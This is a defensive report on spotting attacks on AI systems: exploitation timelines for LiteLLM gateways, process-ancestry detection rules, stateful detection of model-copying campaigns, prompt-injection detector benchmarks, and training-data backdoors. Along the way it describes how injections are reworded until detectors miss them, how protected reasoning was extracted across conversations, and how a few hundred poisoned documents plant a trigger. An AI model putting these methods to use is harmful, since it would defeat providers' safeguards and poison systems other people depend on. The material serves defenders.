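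For newly discovered flaws, the length of the warning depends on when the clock starts. In April 2026 LiteLLM's developers published an advisory about a flaw in how the gateway checks keys. Anyone who could reach the gateway could use it to read the database, including the stored provider keys, without logging in. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, gives the following times, all in UTC:

- **20 April, 21:14:** the advisory appears on LiteLLM's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub.
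- **24 April, 16:17:** it enters GitHub's global advisory database, which many automated warning tools read.
- **26 April, 04:24:** the first attempt reaches sensors run by Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig.

Clark's headline figure of 36 hours (more exactly, 36 hours and seven minutes) is counted from the second date. Counted from the first, the attempt came after five days, seven hours and ten minutes. The shorter time is a fair measure for a company that relies on automated warnings. But an attacker could read the original page from 20 April, so the longer time better describes how long the flaw was public before Sysdig recorded an attempt. Both figures are upper limits on how long attackers took, since somebody may have attacked another gateway earlier.

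This attacker went straight to the three tables that hold the gateway's own keys, the provider keys and the settings. They knew how LiteLLM names its tables, which suggests they had read its code or had help from a language model. They put database commands in the field where a key belongs. No real key looks like that, so one such request in the log is good evidence of an attempted attack, even if it failed. Clark did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards.

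The timing also depends on what counts as an attack. Zenity Labs tracked two other LiteLLM flaws in April 2026, and in both cases the first related requests came long before the first attempts to do damage.

| LiteLLM flaw | Made public | First related requests | First harmful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the database without a login | 20 April | 26 April | 26 April |
| Changing settings without an administrator's rights | 6 April | 7 April | 5 May |
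| Running code through the guardrail tester | 9 or 10 April | 15 April | May |

The second row comes from Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*. Between February and June, Zenity Labs' decoys logged about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to LiteLLM's administrative functions. The first attempts to use the settings function came one day after the flaw became public, but requests that tried to read secret files through it arrived only between 5 and 12 May. The one-day gap that Zenity Labs warns about is therefore right for probing, but four weeks passed before anyone tried to exploit the flaw on its decoys.

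Several accounts of the guardrail flaw conflict. LiteLLM lets administrators write and test their own guardrails, which check the text that passes through the gateway. The tester was supposed to run this code in a restricted space, but an attacker could get out of it and take over the gateway. Vervier (2026) published the details in *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* on 9 April, when there was no fixed version. Zenity Labs dates the disclosure to 10 April, and both the fix and the first probes to 15 April.

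On 15 April Zenity Labs received 520 copies of the same test. Each was a request for the gateway to run a trivial function and return a marker, which would show that the guessed key was valid and that the gateway's tester ran strangers' code. The real attack code came in May, from different addresses, and Zenity Labs later confirmed in a laboratory that it worked on a vulnerable gateway. The hundreds of requests that arrived on the day of the fix were checks that could do no damage by themselves, although the headline of Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) called them exploitation attempts.

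A defender who noticed those checks had at least two weeks to prepare. The useful response was to install the fix and change the administrator key, because the attack only works with that key, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026). Blocking the senders of the checks would not have been enough, since the later attacks came from elsewhere. GitLab's entry is dated 11 May, so a company that learned of the flaw from it would have started responding almost four weeks after the fix came out.

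Attackers also keep trying old flaws. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes more than 2,000 requests between April and June 2026 meant to make the LiteLLM gateway send its master key to an outside server. The technique is based on a flaw that LiteLLM's developers patched in 2024, but most of the requests used a route the patch didn't cover. Installing updates quickly would not have stopped those requests, but limiting outgoing connections could have kept the key from leaving.

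### Three intrusions as the telemetry showed them

Honeypots are best at showing how attacks start, but actual intrusions help show how they continue. In August 2026 Microsoft described three intrusions it had investigated, in a LiteLLM gateway, RAGFlow (software that retrieves documents for a language model) and Kestra (software that runs automated workflows). The table lists the events of each intrusion in the order the telemetry recorded them. Microsoft gives few exact times, so events in the same row may have taken different amounts of time.

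| Step | LiteLLM | RAGFlow | Kestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gateway starts a shell and Python | The server fetches a web address that a stranger supplied | A workflow starts two shells in quick succession |
| 2 | The new process collects keys and passwords and sends them out | Several days pass | The second shell reads the settings of other programs on the machine, including secrets |
| 3 | It downloads a program disguised as a system service | Code runs inside the RAGFlow service and finds where it stores model settings | It downloads a cryptocurrency miner and renames it |
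| 4 | It searches for rival miners and prepares the machine for mining | The code adds a hidden file and makes RAGFlow load it at every start | The miner contacts a mining pool |
| 5 | It copies tables of keys from the database | The hidden file copies each provider key that someone enters | A later workflow collects more data and keeps it in Kestra's own storage |
| 6 | It adds a login key for the attacker and makes regular callbacks | A marker file confirms the installation | No further step reported |

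(A shell is a program that runs typed commands.)

In the LiteLLM case, Microsoft thinks the attacker probably combined two flaws, one that allowed them to run commands and one that allowed them to bypass the login. The attacker's code first read the provider keys from the gateway's environment, the settings an operating system passes to a program when it starts. It had three ways of sending the keys out in case one failed. It sent them out before the machine began preparing to mine cryptocurrency, so a rising electricity or cloud bill would have revealed the mining only after the keys were stolen.

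RAGFlow is the most useful of the three cases for early detection. The server's web client requested an address on a callback service that security testers use, and no new process started. Several days later, the attacker's code ran in the same service. A defender who noticed the callback could have used those days to take the server off the internet, install updates and search the request log for whoever had supplied the address.

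The callback would have been easy to miss. Software that watches only for new processes would not have recorded it, because RAGFlow fetched the page itself. Document systems can also fetch pages as part of their normal work, so only the destination was unusual. Detecting the callback requires comparing the destinations in the network and DNS logs with a list of callback services or with the addresses the server normally contacts.

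One case can't show how often a callback leads to an intrusion. Microsoft doesn't prove that the same person was behind the callback and the intrusion, and the stolen keys went to a different server from the one that received the callback. If GreyNoise is right that researchers cause many callbacks, most won't lead to an intrusion. Microsoft calls the callback a useful precursor because it came before the intrusion. That is reason enough to investigate a callback, since checking a server takes much less work than replacing every key it holds.

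Microsoft was also unsure how the RAGFlow attacker got code to run. It lists several published flaws that could explain it but has low confidence in any particular one, because the code ran inside the service and the monitoring software couldn't identify which part of the service had executed it. A complete log of the requests to RAGFlow might have shown how the attacker did it.

The Kestra attacker probably used a flaw that bypasses the login, then wrote a workflow that ran shell commands. This first step is harder to recognise because Kestra is designed to run commands. The second shell's behaviour was much more unusual, because it used the control channel of Docker, the software that keeps programs on the machine in separate containers, to read the other containers' settings. When the attacker later collected data, they left few files behind because they fetched a script straight into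 a shell and stored the results in Kestra.

### When a gateway starts a shell

Microsoft's main detection relies on process ancestry, the record of which program started which. When an administrator opens a shell, its parent process is usually a login program, not the gateway.

The rule combines three conditions. The parent process's command line must name LiteLLM, RAGFlow or Kestra. The new process must be a shell, a download tool or Python. Its command line must also mention something an intruder would want or need, such as the gateway's environment, the database password, or a way to download or disguise data. Each condition can have an innocent explanation, but a program that forwards questions to a model has little reason to start a shell that looks for passwords. Microsoft still advises adjusting the rule for approved maintenance, and reports no false positive rate.

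The rule works for many entry points because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got in. Whether the attacker guesses the default key, uses an unpublished flaw or persuades an agent to run a command, the operating system records a shell whose parent is the gateway. Wiz makes the same recommendation. On one of its decoys, an attacker used LiteLLM's feature for testing MCP servers to start a miner, then made the test report success and deleted the files. The application's log would have shown a normal connection test, but the process record would have shown the gateway starting Python and Python starting an unknown program.

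The rule also doesn't depend on the names an attacker chooses. On another of Wiz's decoys, an attacker put a miner in a folder named like the one where the coding assistant Claude Code keeps its settings. An administrator of an AI server could easily overlook that folder, but its name doesn't change which process started the miner.

Some thefts never start a new process. In one of the attacks that Zenity Labs captured through the guardrail tester, the code read the environment from inside the gateway and returned the keys in the gateway's reply. The database flaw that Clark describes doesn't require a new process either, because the gateway itself sends the attacker's query. Nor does somebody who logs in with the default key and uses the models for free need a shell. To catch these attacks, the company has to examine gateway requests, database queries and spending. Wiz's phrase "regardless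 of the entry vector" therefore applies only to attackers who run commands as separate processes.

The rule also has smaller gaps. It checks only the immediate parent, so if the gateway starts a shell and that shell starts another to search for passwords, the rule doesn't match the second shell. Microsoft provides a separate rule for any common tool that reads the environment, whatever started it. If the appliance company used a different gateway, it would have to add that gateway's name to the rule. A coding agent starts shells all day, often with good reason, so the company would need to look at what each shell does and which request led to it.

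Monitoring process ancestry detects an attack later than monitoring for probes. A request for the model list arrives during reconnaissance, and a callback shows that part of an attack works, but a shell under the gateway process means that exploitation has succeeded. Catching it at that point still counts as early detection, but leaves little time to respond. In the LiteLLM intrusion, the first process collected the keys and sent them out, probably before an analyst could open the alert.

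After a probe, the appliance company might check that the gateway is up to date and that the default key doesn't work. If the gateway starts a shell that reads secrets, software should disconnect the machine without waiting for an analyst. The company should then replace the provider key and the database password, even if it finds no sign that anyone has used them.

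## Can a series of queries give an attack away?

An attacker who only queries a model doesn't need to start a shell or contact an unfamiliar address, so process and network records may show nothing unusual. Each query can look harmless too. But some attacks take thousands or even millions of queries, and a detector that compares each query with earlier ones can find a pattern. Researchers call this stateful detection.

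Fooling a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, often takes many queries because the attacker can't see inside the model. They submit an input, look at the answer, change the input slightly and try again until the model gets it wrong. An attacker who wants to copy a model needs many of its answers to train the copy on. Someone who wants a model to do something it refuses may also try one wording after another, as players of the Freysa game did 482 times.

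Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, surveyed more than 100 papers on model stealing and how to prevent it. They point out that detection only tells the owner that somebody is trying to copy the model, or already has, and can't protect the model by itself. An early alarm is valuable because the owner can't take back answers the attacker has already received.

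### Comparing queries

Researchers developed the first stateful methods for classifiers, mostly of images. *PRADA* (2018), by Juuti and colleagues, describes a detector for attempts to copy a model. It measures the distances between a customer's successive queries, where a small distance means that two inputs are similar. The method assumes that an ordinary customer's distances follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An attacker who mixes real pictures with artificially altered ones tends to produce a different shape. PRADA checks the shape with the Shapiro-Wilk test, which computes

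*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)².

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, *x̄* is their average, and *a*ᵢ are fixed weights calculated for the normal distribution. *W* is close to 1 when the distances fit that distribution, and PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold.

The detector depends on an accurate baseline, because ordinary queries to a model that reads traffic signs may look quite different from those to another model. It also doesn't suit every attack. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA insensitive to KnockoffNets, a more general copying method, in simulated attacks on two image classifiers.

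In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner turned to attackers who want to fool a classifier. Such an attacker keeps submitting slightly different versions of one input, so their queries resemble each other far more than an ordinary customer's do. The detector works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns each new query into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists.
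2. The detector measures the distance from the new list to every list it has stored.
3. It averages the *k* smallest distances, *d*₁ to *d*ₖ.
4. It flags the query if (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k* < *ρ*, where *ρ* is the threshold.

The first step matters because comparing raw pixels is unreliable, as *AdvQDet* (2024) notes. Rotating or shifting a photo changes nearly every pixel, although the picture is the same.

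### A worked example

Suppose the appliance company adds a classifier that decides from photos of returned kettles whether the damage is a factory fault. Somebody who dropped their kettle edits the photo a little at a time, hoping the classifier will eventually accept it. The detector in this example reduces each photo to two numbers to keep the arithmetic short, though a real one would use many more. We set *k* to 3, as in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which applied the method to a different attack, and we set the threshold to 0.5.

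The detector has stored five photos. A, B and C are earlier versions of the edited photo, while D and E come from other customers. Two new photos arrive. The next edited version is at (5.0, 5.0), and an honest customer's photo is at (9.0, 5.0).

| Stored photo | Position | Distance to the edited photo | Distance to the honest customer's photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5.0, 5.1) | 0.10 | 4.00 |
| B | (5.3, 5.4) | 0.50 | 3.72 |
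| C | (5.0, 4.7) | 0.30 | 4.01 |
| D | (9.0, 8.0) | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| E | (1.0, 2.0) | 5.00 | 8.54 |

The three nearest photos to the edited one are at distances of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. Their average is 0.30, which is below the threshold, so the detector flags the edited photo. For the honest customer's photo, the average is (3.00 + 3.72 + 4.00) / 3 = 3.57, so it passes.

Another honest customer might take four photos of one kettle from nearly the same angle. If the last photo's average distance from the other three is 0.40, the detector flags this customer too. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would fix that but would also let the edited photo through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors. The limits depend on how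 many false positives the operator accepts, so the problem isn't just a badly chosen threshold.

The example also assumes that the detector compares photos from all accounts, but the 2019 method keeps a separate history for each account. If the attacker had sent A, B and C from three different accounts, each history would contain only one of the photos, and the detector would not raise an alert.

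### Shared histories and combined signals

*Blacklight* (2020), by Li and colleagues, describes a detector that compares queries from all users. To do this quickly, it hashes many small pieces of each input and stores some of the hashes as a fingerprint. Two versions of the same photo have many pieces in common, so their fingerprints overlap. A single hash of the whole photo wouldn't work, because changing one pixel would change the entire hash.

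Li and colleagues tested the 2019 method on a standard set of small pictures and found that it flagged only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, partly because it clears its history after every alarm. It needs *k* stored queries before it can check the next one, so it can flag at most one query in every *k* + 1. That is a quarter with *k* = 3 and would be about 2 percent with *k* = 50. One alarm is enough to stop the attack if the operator then closes the account, unless the attacker has other accounts.

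These methods work less well for software that recognises malware. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a program either uses a certain system function or it doesn't, and it must still work after the attacker has altered it. Attackers therefore change malware in different ways than images, which produces a different series of queries. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) combines several indicators for this case, including the distance between queries, the features they share, and how badly a neural network reconstructs a query after compressing it. Each indicator gives a score between 0 and 1, and another model uses all the scores to predict whether an attack is under way. MalProtect keeps one query history for all users and drops the oldest queries when the history is full.

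In tests with Android and Windows malware, MalProtect cut the evasion rate, the share of attacks in which the classifier accepts the malware, by more than 80 percent. If 50 of 100 attacks succeeded without it, fewer than ten would succeed with it. The older methods did much worse in the same tests. The evasion rate doesn't measure how many legitimate programs the detector flags, which an operator would also want to know.

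In later work, attackers defeated several of these methods by adapting to them. The methods still have some use because adapting takes extra effort. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need roughly three to ten times more queries to get past PRADA.

### Why prompts are harder to compare

Unrelated users often send a chatbot nearly identical messages, though they rarely do the same with photos sent to a classifier. Every day, hundreds of the appliance company's customers ask where their parcel is. A detector that flagged messages for resembling earlier ones would raise many false alarms and might still miss the attacker.

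A single prompt in a copying campaign can also be ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data and complete reasoning. Many analysts might write a similar prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became suspicious because variations of such prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

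The content of some queries does help reveal an attack. A language model often works through a problem in a long internal text before it answers, and providers usually show customers only a summary. The full text is valuable to anyone copying the model, so requests that try to extract it are a good thing to look for. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's countermeasures, reports that OpenAI trained the same small model on either full reasoning or summaries and final answers, and that the version trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* lists two more of OpenAI's warning signs: users who score the model's responses and users who generate large amounts of synthetic data.

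### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed three campaigns to Chinese AI labs. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges (a prompt and its answer) from DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and more than 13 million from MiniMax. The three labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them.

Shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing revealed that DeepSeek's accounts were working together. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used hundreds of accounts of different types, but details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax through similar details and the computers it used, and found that the timing fitted the company's public product plans.

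Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch when a new model comes out, so the switch would be weak evidence of an attack without the other signs.

The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Google's Gemini model show its full reasoning. At least one told Gemini to reason in the same language as the user's question, and the wide range of questions suggested that somebody wanted to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but it doesn't say how many accounts were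 involved. Private companies and researchers around the world had made such attempts, according to Google, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese labs.

The largest campaign came later. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba-affiliated operators of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September. According to The Hacker News' summary, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company had by then detected seven campaigns since February and counted 151 million exchanges from Alibaba-affiliated operators between May and July. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* adds that this traffic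 peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods and may describe one campaign. If they do, either most of the traffic came after 5 June, when Anthropic already knew about the operation, or Anthropic later found a lot of traffic it had missed.

OpenAI's case involved far fewer prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt that began in the first week of July to extract its models' protected reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts with a similar pattern from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users was 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation.

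| Campaign | Period | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in Anthropic | Reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, in Lawfare | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | Under 1,152 |
| Alibaba at its peak, in The Jerusalem Post | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Under 860 |
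| OpenAI's case, in Johnson | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Google's case, in Google Threat Intelligence Group | Reported in February | Over 100,000 | Not given | Unknown |

The counts come from the companies under attack, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which would hurt its Chinese competitors. OpenAI says people working for Moonshot were behind a core part of the July activity, but it isn't sure that all the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence of Moonshot's involvement. The US government supports the companies' general account. A joint advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on Chinese distillation of American models names six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

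### Why limits on single accounts are weak

A provider could try to stop copying by limiting how much each account may send. If a campaign needs *N* exchanges in *T* days and the limit is *L* exchanges per account per day, the attacker needs

*N* / (*L* × *T*) accounts.

The first Alibaba figure covers 45 days. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, the operators would have needed 28,800,000 / (100 × 45) = 6,400 accounts, and they had more than 25,000. 25,000 accounts would have been too few only if the provider had limited every customer to fewer than 26 exchanges a day. A programmer with a coding agent can use that many in a morning, because the agent sends a new request at every step. In OpenAI's case, even a limit of five prompts a day would not have blocked an average user.

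These are averages, and some accounts were presumably much busier than others. On Alibaba's peak day, an average of 860 exchanges per account would mean one every 100 seconds, day and night. A limit could catch such an account, but it would also catch many companies whose software runs around the clock.

Closing accounts one at a time has a similar weakness. Anthropic describes commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each banned account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

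### Linking accounts

Providers therefore look for linked accounts. Anthropic has built tools that look for coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats disrupting coordinated campaigns as a separate task from protecting individual requests. 新智元 reports that OpenAI now bans whole networks, which can mean thousands or tens of thousands of accounts in a week.

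The companies don't publish their exact methods, but the basic idea is to link accounts that share a payment card, a network address or an unusual prompt, then examine each connected group as if it were one customer. If 400 accounts each send 25 variations of a prompt, each account looks unremarkable by itself, but the group has sent 10,000 variations.

Linking accounts through a series of weak connections can also group unrelated people. Thousands of students may share a university's network address, and if one of them resells access to an attacker, a rule that accepts every link would put them all in the attacker's group. A shared payment card is better evidence than a shared address, and sending the same odd prompt in the same minute is better evidence than using the same model.

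Attackers make the groups harder to detect. The proxy network with 20,000 accounts mixed queries meant to copy the model with requests from unrelated customers. The Hacker News reports that some labs also sent their own users' questions to Claude without telling the users, and kept the answers for training. A detector that reads those prompts would find genuine questions from real people. Other labs bought saved conversations from proxy operators. Those labs need no account, so the provider can only look for the proxy.

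A campaign can also be spread across several providers, so that each sees only part of the series. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the Chinese companies sent their requests through AI developers, cloud services and aggregators, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. The agencies advise providers to compare their records, and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and authorities.

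### Requests spread over several turns

An attacker can also split one request into parts. Suppose somebody asks the support assistant how large a refund it can issue on its own, which faults don't require a photo, and whether a certain order is still under warranty. They then report one of the faults that don't require a photo. Honest customers ask each of these questions. The sequence of questions is a little suspicious, but a detector that checks one message at a time can't detect it.

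A detector could reread the whole conversation after every message, but over a 20-message conversation it would read 210 messages, counting repeats. It could read less by keeping a short running note, such as "has asked about refund limits", and checking only the note and the latest message, though it could then miss an attack if the note left out a relevant detail. Neither method would link questions that an attacker asked from different accounts on different days.

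The July campaign against OpenAI crossed conversations in this way. Johnson explains that the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, where they got the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI banned the accounts and fixed the flaw that let data from one conversation work in another. The fix protects better than the bans because it doesn't depend on recognising the next group of users. It was possible because the attack relied on a specific flaw, and no such fix exists for a customer who asks four reasonable questions.

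A provider may have every message a user sent and still not know what they were for, because the harm can happen outside its platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who made innocuous requests and probably used the answers for malicious purposes elsewhere.

### Heavy users and privacy

Many legitimate customers resemble attackers. The appliance company's application sends the model the same instructions with every customer's question, around the clock, so its prompts are repetitive and concentrated on one subject. When the assistant launches, the company's new account suddenly becomes very busy. The NSA, CISA and FBI tell providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use and for traffic on the scale of a large company, and a successful launch could produce both.

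Companies that test models have an even bigger problem because their normal work shows most of the warning signs of distillation. They send thousands of variations of a question, ask one model to score another's answers, and sometimes study a model's reasoning. Distillation can also be legitimate, since AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The provider has to find out who the customer is and what they are doing, and the prompts may not reveal either. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because attackers often used these routes. Real students and researchers now have to pass the same checks. Anthropic's February report gives no false positive rate, so it doesn't show how often such customers lose access by mistake.

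Linking accounts also reduces customers' privacy. To find coordinated accounts, the provider has to compare payment details, network addresses and the content of prompts across customers, including those who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers at the lab, and the same kind of information could presumably identify someone who asks a chatbot about an illness.

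Stateful detection requires the provider to keep some record of earlier queries, which is a problem for customers who have paid for zero data retention. Storing fingerprints instead of text makes a leak less harmful, but a thief who already has a copy of a confidential document can still compute its fingerprint and check whether a customer sent it. Deleting the history after a day would reduce this risk, but an attacker could then avoid detection by spreading the queries over a month. When providers exchange information about suspicious accounts, a customer wrongly flagged by one provider could also come under suspicion at the others.

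The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. The provider can ask a customer it suspects to prove who they are, which is a nuisance but gives an honest company a chance to explain. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers, so that the stolen data is less useful for training. This may work well against attackers, because they can't easily tell that the answers have changed. But if the provider mistook the appliance company's support assistant for part of a copying campaign, the company couldn't easily tell either, and its customers would get worse answers.

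## Can poisoned content, data and model files be caught before they act?

Hostile material often reaches an AI system well before it does damage. In NVIDIA's retrieval example, the poisoned forum post stayed in the database until an employee asked about its topic. A poisoned dataset may sit unused for months before somebody trains a model on it, and a malicious model file does nothing until a program opens it. In the meantime, defenders can examine the material, even if they know nothing about who sent it.

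### Checking documents as they arrive

The nightly program that copies support cases into the appliance company's document store is a convenient place for checks, such as a search for long runs of invisible characters like those in NVIDIA's example. Single invisible characters are usually harmless, because some emoji and several languages need them.

The program can also look for instructions where the store should hold data. This is easy for an order number but hard for customers' emails, which often ask for refunds. But few customers address the assistant or mention its tools. A change of language can also indicate an injection. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 web pages with injections, 32,187 of them based on injections from live websites. In 24.4 percent of cases, the injection and the page had no language in common, and most of these were English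 instructions on a page in another language.

An application can use provenance, the record of where a text came from, to limit what the assistant may do after reading a note, though provenance can't show that the note is malicious. *The AI Security Pyramid of Pain* (Ward, Harguess and colleagues, 2024) recommends labelling data with its origin and any later changes. If the store marks case notes as containing customers' words, the application could require an employee's approval for any refund while such a note is in the model's input.

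The program can also use this record to detect sudden changes to a source. The returns policy might change twice a year, always from the same two accounts. An edit from a third account at three in the morning is then worth reviewing before the assistant quotes it.

### How well injection detectors work

Many operators also use a trained classifier, usually a small language model that scores how much a text resembles a prompt injection. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software holds back anything that scores above it.

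Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these detectors on the kind of text that agents read. Some of it came from AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel and banking tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Liu ran the tool calls that both provide for solving each task, without any model, to get harmless results. Liu then planted injections, ran the calls again and labelled any result that changed as injected. The rest of the text came from BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers.

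The first three columns of figures show the share of injections that some of the detectors caught when Liu set their thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless texts. The last column uses each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
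| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |

A company that chose a detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses 98 percent of the injections in AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 texts from BIPIA. The score in the table covers only BIPIA attacks that PIGuard hadn't seen, but those attacks came in the same kinds of emails and tables as the training texts.

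PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of the tool results containing those instructions and 55.8 percent of those containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording didn't improve detection when the surrounding text was unlike the training data. Horizon-Labs had trained on text that resembled tool results, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources that could be checked.

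False alarms follow a similar pattern. PIGuard gave its highest score to a tool result that said only "Password updated." It flagged 29.5 percent of harmless results, and because one false alarm can stop a whole task, this would have stopped 59.8 percent of the AgentDojo tasks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) attributes many such errors to format, reporting that wrapping harmless text in JSON, which many tools use for their results, mainly increases false positives. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), one detector had a false positive rate of 4.2 percent but caught only 8 percent of indirect injections. Another caught 99.8 percent of attacks but flagged 82.4 percent of harmless prompts.

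Poor training data may be part of the problem. The security company HiddenLayer assessed eleven public datasets of prompt injections and recommended only four, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. Some of the others had unreliable labels or none.

Researchers wrote the attacks in most benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues offer a more realistic test. Each of their pages also has a clean copy, which prevents a detector from scoring well just by recognising the topic. When the models read the pages as HTML, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 97 percent of the injections but flagged 14 percent of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 percent of the clean pages and caught about 80 percent of the injections. (The catch rates follow from the published accuracy and false positive figures.)

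A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained beat both, catching about 98 percent of injections and flagging 1.35 percent of clean pages. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, so a company could afford to run it on everything. But it was trained and tested on pages from the same benchmark, and Liu's results suggest that it would do worse on other material. The benchmark also favours detectors in general, because Chen and colleagues found its injections with a classifier, keyword rules and a vote among three language models, and it leaves out any injection that those methods missed.

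All these figures come from fixed attacks, and Liu calls the detection rates upper bounds. An attacker who can download a detector can keep rewording an injection until the detector lets it through. Chen and colleagues tested rewording against seven agents, with no detector screening the pages the agents read. The original injections succeeded in 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks, depending on the agent. With up to 64 attempts, and revisions based on how the agent reacted, they succeeded in 31 to 95 percent.

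The detector should also run separately from the assistant, because a model may follow an injection during a task even when it is able to detect it. Chen and colleagues found that in 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page when asked only to classify it.

False alarms do less harm during the nightly copy than in the middle of a conversation. If the copying program wrongly holds back 2 percent of 300 case notes, an employee has six to read in the morning, but an order lookup blocked by mistake leaves a customer without an answer.

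### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data usually wants to plant a backdoor, which stays inactive until a certain trigger appears. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

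The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. Each model had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and its training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

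One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked for every size of model. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, and the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

The clean data probably does little to weaken what the model learns from the poisoned examples, because it almost never contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn.

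Gibberish is fairly harmless, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. However, the researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors, but only slowly.

A data team can't expect to find 250 poisoned documents by reading a sample. If the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would include a poisoned one only about 1 percent of the time. A filter for gibberish would catch the poisoned documents in this experiment, but it would miss fluent poisoned text.

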